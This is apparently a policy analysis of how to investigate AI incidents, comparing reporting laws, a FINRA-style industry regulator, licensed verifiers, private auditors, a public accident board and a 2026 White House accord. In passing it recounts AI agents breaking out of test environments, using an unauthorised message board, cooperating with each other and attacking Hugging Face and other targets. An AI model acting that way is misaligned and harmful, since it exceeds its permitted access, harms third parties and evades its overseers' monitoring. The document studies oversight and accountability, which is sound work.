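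Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would help a government follow trends, but nobody could use such reports to check one developer's account of an incident. It would be better to specify which records developers must keep, so that a company that avoided writing things down would be breaking the law. Arnold and Llerena also note that companies that volunteer information now face more scrutiny than less cooperative rivals. A general duty to report removes this disadvantage.

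Early reports are often wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their first explanations of why their models had attacked other companies. A regulator that treated a 72-hour report as final would have recorded the wrong causes. Writing a long report during an attack also leaves staff less time to stop it.

These are good reasons to keep the first report short, but not to leave it uncorrected. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a simple notice first if a fuller report would get in the way of the response, and provide the details once the incident is over. The EU's Code already has a similar process, in which developers update their first report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but isn't required to,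 so the developer could leave a mistaken explanation on file.

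## Proposals for an industry regulator or licensed outside investigators

The reporting laws leave the developer to investigate its own incident, even in the EU, where the authorities can demand its records. Several proposals would give some of that work to someone else.

The proposal with the most powerful backers is a private regulator modelled on FINRA. Google, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent all want one, and Thomas (2026) works out the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license private verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors with deep access to a company's records. Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a public board like those that investigate transport accidents in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging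 Technology.

Only the accident board would mainly investigate incidents. The FINRA-style body would mainly test models before release and examine developers' practices. Licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety measures work, and private auditors would do the same and return after a serious incident. The difference matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A regulator that waited for developers to submit finished models would never have received that model.

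The first column of the table is based on Thomas, and the second on Freedman and Hadfield's description of the FRONTIER Act. The last column is based on the assumption that an accident board would work like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes.

| | FINRA-style body | Licensed verifiers | Private auditors | Accident board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
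| Who appoints the investigator? | The body's board, through its staff | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | The developer, on standard terms | The government |
| Who pays? | Computing providers, through a levy | Probably the developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | The body, under rules a federal agency approves | Not specified | Both sides, but the auditor can adjust it | The board |
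| Who can compel records? | The body, through binding rules | Not specified | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires access | The board |
| Who can publish? | Not specified | Not specified | Auditor and developer, in summary or with redactions | The board |

### A FINRA for AI

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed the FINRA model in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argued that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so each developer skimps on safety unless all must follow the same rules. Google adopted the structure in June, and Hassabis published his own version on 14 July.

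Three days later Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, AI companies had complained about improvised government action. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

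Hassabis wants industry-funded, independent technical experts to review models under federal oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering it in the United States.

Thomas's version goes further. Membership would be mandatory for every developer with a model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a threshold close to the one in the California and New York laws. Examiners would look at how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a developer uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests. A federal agency, built around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and enforce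 the rules itself if the body did not.

Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. The budget would have to be generous, because he expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year.

Thomas's plan for the board is less convincing. He wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and notes that FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. On a board of that size, ten industry governors who voted together would need only two of the other twelve to win. He would also require new governors to have the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent ones. He wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would let developers block candidates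 they expected to be tough. In 1938, the only New York Stock Exchange governor who voted to act against Whitney's friends represented the public, and under Thomas's rule the brokers on the board could have kept him off it.

Thomas says little about incidents. When a member contests a finding, the body he proposes would first seek a settlement that fixes the problem, and would hold a formal hearing only if that failed. He does not say what the body would publish, so a developer could correct a fault without outsiders learning of it.

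One of his smaller ideas was for each developer to name safety officers, who would form a committee across companies and could contact the body's board directly. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board. If a safety officer had told the committee, Anthropic might have searched its own records two months earlier, and the UK AI Security Institute might have cut off its tests' internet access before its agents attacked anyone. But the officer might not have heard about the message board, given how poorly early warnings spread inside OpenAI.

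The plan has stalled, at least in public. Thomas thinks the full version requires legislation, but Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the end of September. Thomas suggests that the president could start with a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate at the government's request.

### One body or several

The Cato Institute accepts much of the case for private expertise but objects to giving one organisation so many powers. A body that could block a release might cost a developer billions of dollars, so courts would insist on close government control, as the Alpine case suggests. The resulting approvals and appeals would remove the speed that made a private body attractive. Cato thinks roughly this happened to securities self-regulation after 1975.

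Cato instead proposes several private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the field. The evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Private bodies would write standards, test models and carry out audits. A federal agency would decide whether to compel disclosure, punish a developer or suspend a model, or would promptly review any such decision before it took effect.

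This division of work makes sense for testing but suits incidents less well. The attack on Hugging Face looked like a matter for the cyber evaluator, but some of the most important questions were about what OpenAI had rewarded in training and why agents had cooperated. Several evaluators might each examine part of the case, much as two SEC offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other's examinations. Cato itself warns that developers might seek out the most lenient evaluator.

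Requiring a review before anyone can compel disclosure could also let a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days do so before the review ends. An order to preserve records would have to take effect immediately, even if the order to hand them over had to wait. This would be a small burden on the developer, and Cato's proposal could easily include it.

Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for shared testing tools but not fund the people who define what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

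They also want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased systems. METR worried in August that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. A multi-year commitment would greatly ease that worry, because the developer could not quietly withdraw after one harsh report.

Nguyen and colleagues note that tests of hacking or biological abilities can produce findings that are dangerous to publish and that the government may classify, a problem FINRA never had. They propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for people with security clearance. They want to settle these categories before the first sensitive finding, because secrecy tends to spread when it has no defined limits.

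### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards, which its sponsors prefer to a patchwork of state laws.

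Freedman and Hadfield support the bill because it would license Independent Verification Organizations, groups of technical experts outside the AI companies. A verifier would assess whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Assessing a framework is different from reconstructing an incident, though a careful verifier might find an incident while doing so. For example, a verifier who checked how Anthropic monitored its security tests before July might have noticed that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

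Freedman and Hadfield expect the bill to create a market for verification. Engineers could then build careers outside the AI companies, and insurers could get risk assessments from someone other than the developer. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers also have an incentive to be lenient. Licensing protects against this only if the licensing authority can recognise poor work and is willing to withdraw licences.

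Thomas doubts that an authority could check licensed auditors' work cheaply. Discussing an earlier proposal for such auditors, he argued that the authority would have to duplicate their work by running its own tests to know whether their results were valid. He thinks it would be simpler for a self-regulatory organisation to do the audits itself. But the authority could save money by repeating only a sample of the audits.

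Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Private auditors with deep access

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, before the year's break-ins became public. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. Such an audit would have covered what the agreement between OpenAI and METR left out, such as OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack.

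Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. The researchers recommend that the most advanced developers be audited at this level soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Nobody can do that yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to make it possible.

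A serious incident would trigger a new review, because it may show that an earlier audit's conclusions no longer hold. Auditors could widen the scope as they found problems. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version.

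Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a developer or after leaving one. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The weak point is funding, because they don't settle who should pay and say only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study. Their plan also depends on developers agreeing to audits, although governments could require one before buying a company's models.

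In September Sam Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, and leaders of several other companies made similar calls. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. Its conditions include that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the developer. OpenAI's right to redact METR's report would be hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

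The letter proposes that evaluators examine "any significant incidents of real-world harm". Read literally, this wording excludes near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but attacks nobody. Outsiders are least likely to hear about those incidents from a victim.

### A public accident board

Dixon and Frase compared incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Transport did better, partly because investigators looked for the root cause of accidents and used their findings to improve safety rules. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents.

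The NTSB has most of the powers that AI investigators lacked in 2026. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent, Congress funds it, and it can subpoena records and publish its findings. It lets manufacturers and airlines supply experts who help establish the facts, but its own staff write the analysis. OpenAI's researchers could have helped such a board find and interpret transcripts, as they did for METR, without any say over the published report.

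Dixon and Frase also suggest an equivalent of a flight recorder, which could save a "snapshot" of a model's technical data during an incident. They would require developers to build systems with investigations in mind. With a recording standard, METR and Redwood would have had the exact times of the agents' actions instead of having to estimate them. Dixon and Frase acknowledge that recorders raise concerns about trade secrets and security.

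A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. Anthropic took about three months to notice its model's April break-in, and a board would not have known about it until then either. Dixon and Frase would add mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have used the public channel, but nobody outside Anthropic seems to have noticed the April break-in.

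Thomas's main argument against remedies after the fact is that some AI disasters may be irreversible. That is a good reason to test models before release, but it does not make investigations less useful. An accident board could have learned from the break-ins of 2026, which caused limited damage. More than two years after the proposal, the United States still has no such board.

### The White House accord

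On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that was much weaker than any of the four designs. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive the results.

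Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and describes it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

As written, the auditor's job under the accord resembles the one the SEC created at the New York Stock Exchange in 2005. The exchange's auditor also reported to the SEC, but the accord's auditor reports to the company's own directors, and no public agency has a role comparable to the SEC's.

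Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but her reading of the accord is fair. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

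The promise covers controls but not incidents, so a developer could keep it and still investigate its next break-in alone. However, an auditor who tested the monitoring would have good reason to ask about any attack it had missed. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's contact, two days after the signing. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals may make employees less forthcoming with the accord's auditors.

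### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). State rules required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors.

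The study covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system, in which the auditor was randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but re-measurement showed that 59% did. Auditors had therefore wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character.

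Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest drop. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

The finding about incentives should carry over to AI fairly well, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can drop one that causes trouble, just as a factory could. A central fund would be easier to run for a dozen developers than for hundreds of factories, and Thomas's levy could finance it. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't show whether a levy would achieve much on its own.

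Random assignment would be harder, because few groups have the skills to investigate an advanced model. The same three or four teams would investigate the same developers repeatedly, and some of their staff would hope to work for those developers. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, but they would also shrink the small pool of experts.

Random re-checks are also less likely to include a false report when there are few audits. If an auditor files 20 false reports in a year and someone re-checks one report in five at random, the chance of re-checking at least one false report is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the auditor files only one, the chance is 20%. There are so few AI audits that it would make sense to re-check all of them.

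A technician can also re-measure a chimney in an afternoon and compare the result with a fixed legal limit, whereas there is no agreed limit for how often an agent may misbehave. A second team can check the first team's work only if the transcripts survive. The second team could repeat a completeness check like METR's fairly easily, but it could not rerun a model that the developer had shut down. The accord also lacks the threat that made the factories cut their pollution, because no regulator is prepared to act on a bad report.

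### Capture, delay and coercion

Critics who fear weak regulation expect the largest developers to control an industry body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, all with great political influence. He replies that every form of regulation is at risk of industry control, and that AI companies already shape policy through lobbying that the public can't see. He also thinks a supervisor could watch a dozen members more closely than thousands, and that each member would want the body to scrutinise its rivals.

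The point about rivals is weaker for incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents within three weeks in the summer of 2026, and each would have known that a harsh investigation of a competitor could set the standard for investigations of its own incidents. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts that an industry body will enforce its rules just enough to keep the government out. Thomas relies on the same threat of government action, which is weak while the president opposes legislation.

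Large members might also write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Thomas thinks this matters less in AI than among small brokers because an advanced model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. He may be right about today's developers, but the cost of reaching a fixed computing threshold is likely to fall. He would let the supervisor, not the members, change the threshold.

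The opposite complaint is that any such body would slow American developers down. In July David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed the strength of a new Chinese model partly on America "tying itself in knots" over government approval of AI. Thomas answers that a private body can update its rules faster than Congress or the courts can. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions often take a few months.

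These objections mostly concern the power to delay or forbid a release. An investigator of past incidents would not need that power. It would need the power to compel records, though, and Cato would keep even that power under public control. The developer would still have to spend some staff time and take on some legal risk.

A public investigator would also have to compete for staff. Thomas admits that Congress could let a government agency match AI engineers' pay, but says it does not in practice. This is a serious obstacle for an agency that has to test every new model. An accident board would need far fewer engineers, because it would work on only a few serious incidents at a time and could borrow experts from the industry to help establish the facts.
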